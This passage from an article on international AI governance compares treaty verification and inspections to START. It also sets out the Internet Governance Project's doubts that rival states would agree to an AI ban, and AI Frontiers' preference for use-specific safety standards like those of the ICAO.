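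Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring under START despite their deep mistrust, which also weakens the claim that rivals would never accept inspections. No higher authority could force either country to comply, so each relied on its ability to respond if the other cheated. Responding in time would be harder with AI, because a violator might finish a dangerous model before its rival could react. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

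The Internet Governance Project has a more practical reason for doubt. It once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that designing one was easier than getting rival states to commit to it. It expects the same problem with AI. If it is right, governments won't agree on the kind of ban that would give a state a strong reason to hide its training. Developers would mostly face national rules, which they could often comply with or openly avoid by moving elsewhere.

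AI Frontiers favours rules for particular uses of AI, modelled on those of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. A safety standard for an AI system in a hospital or an aircraft would apply wherever the system was trained, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving the training. But such a standard wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model, which is why supporters of the draft treaty want limits on computing.
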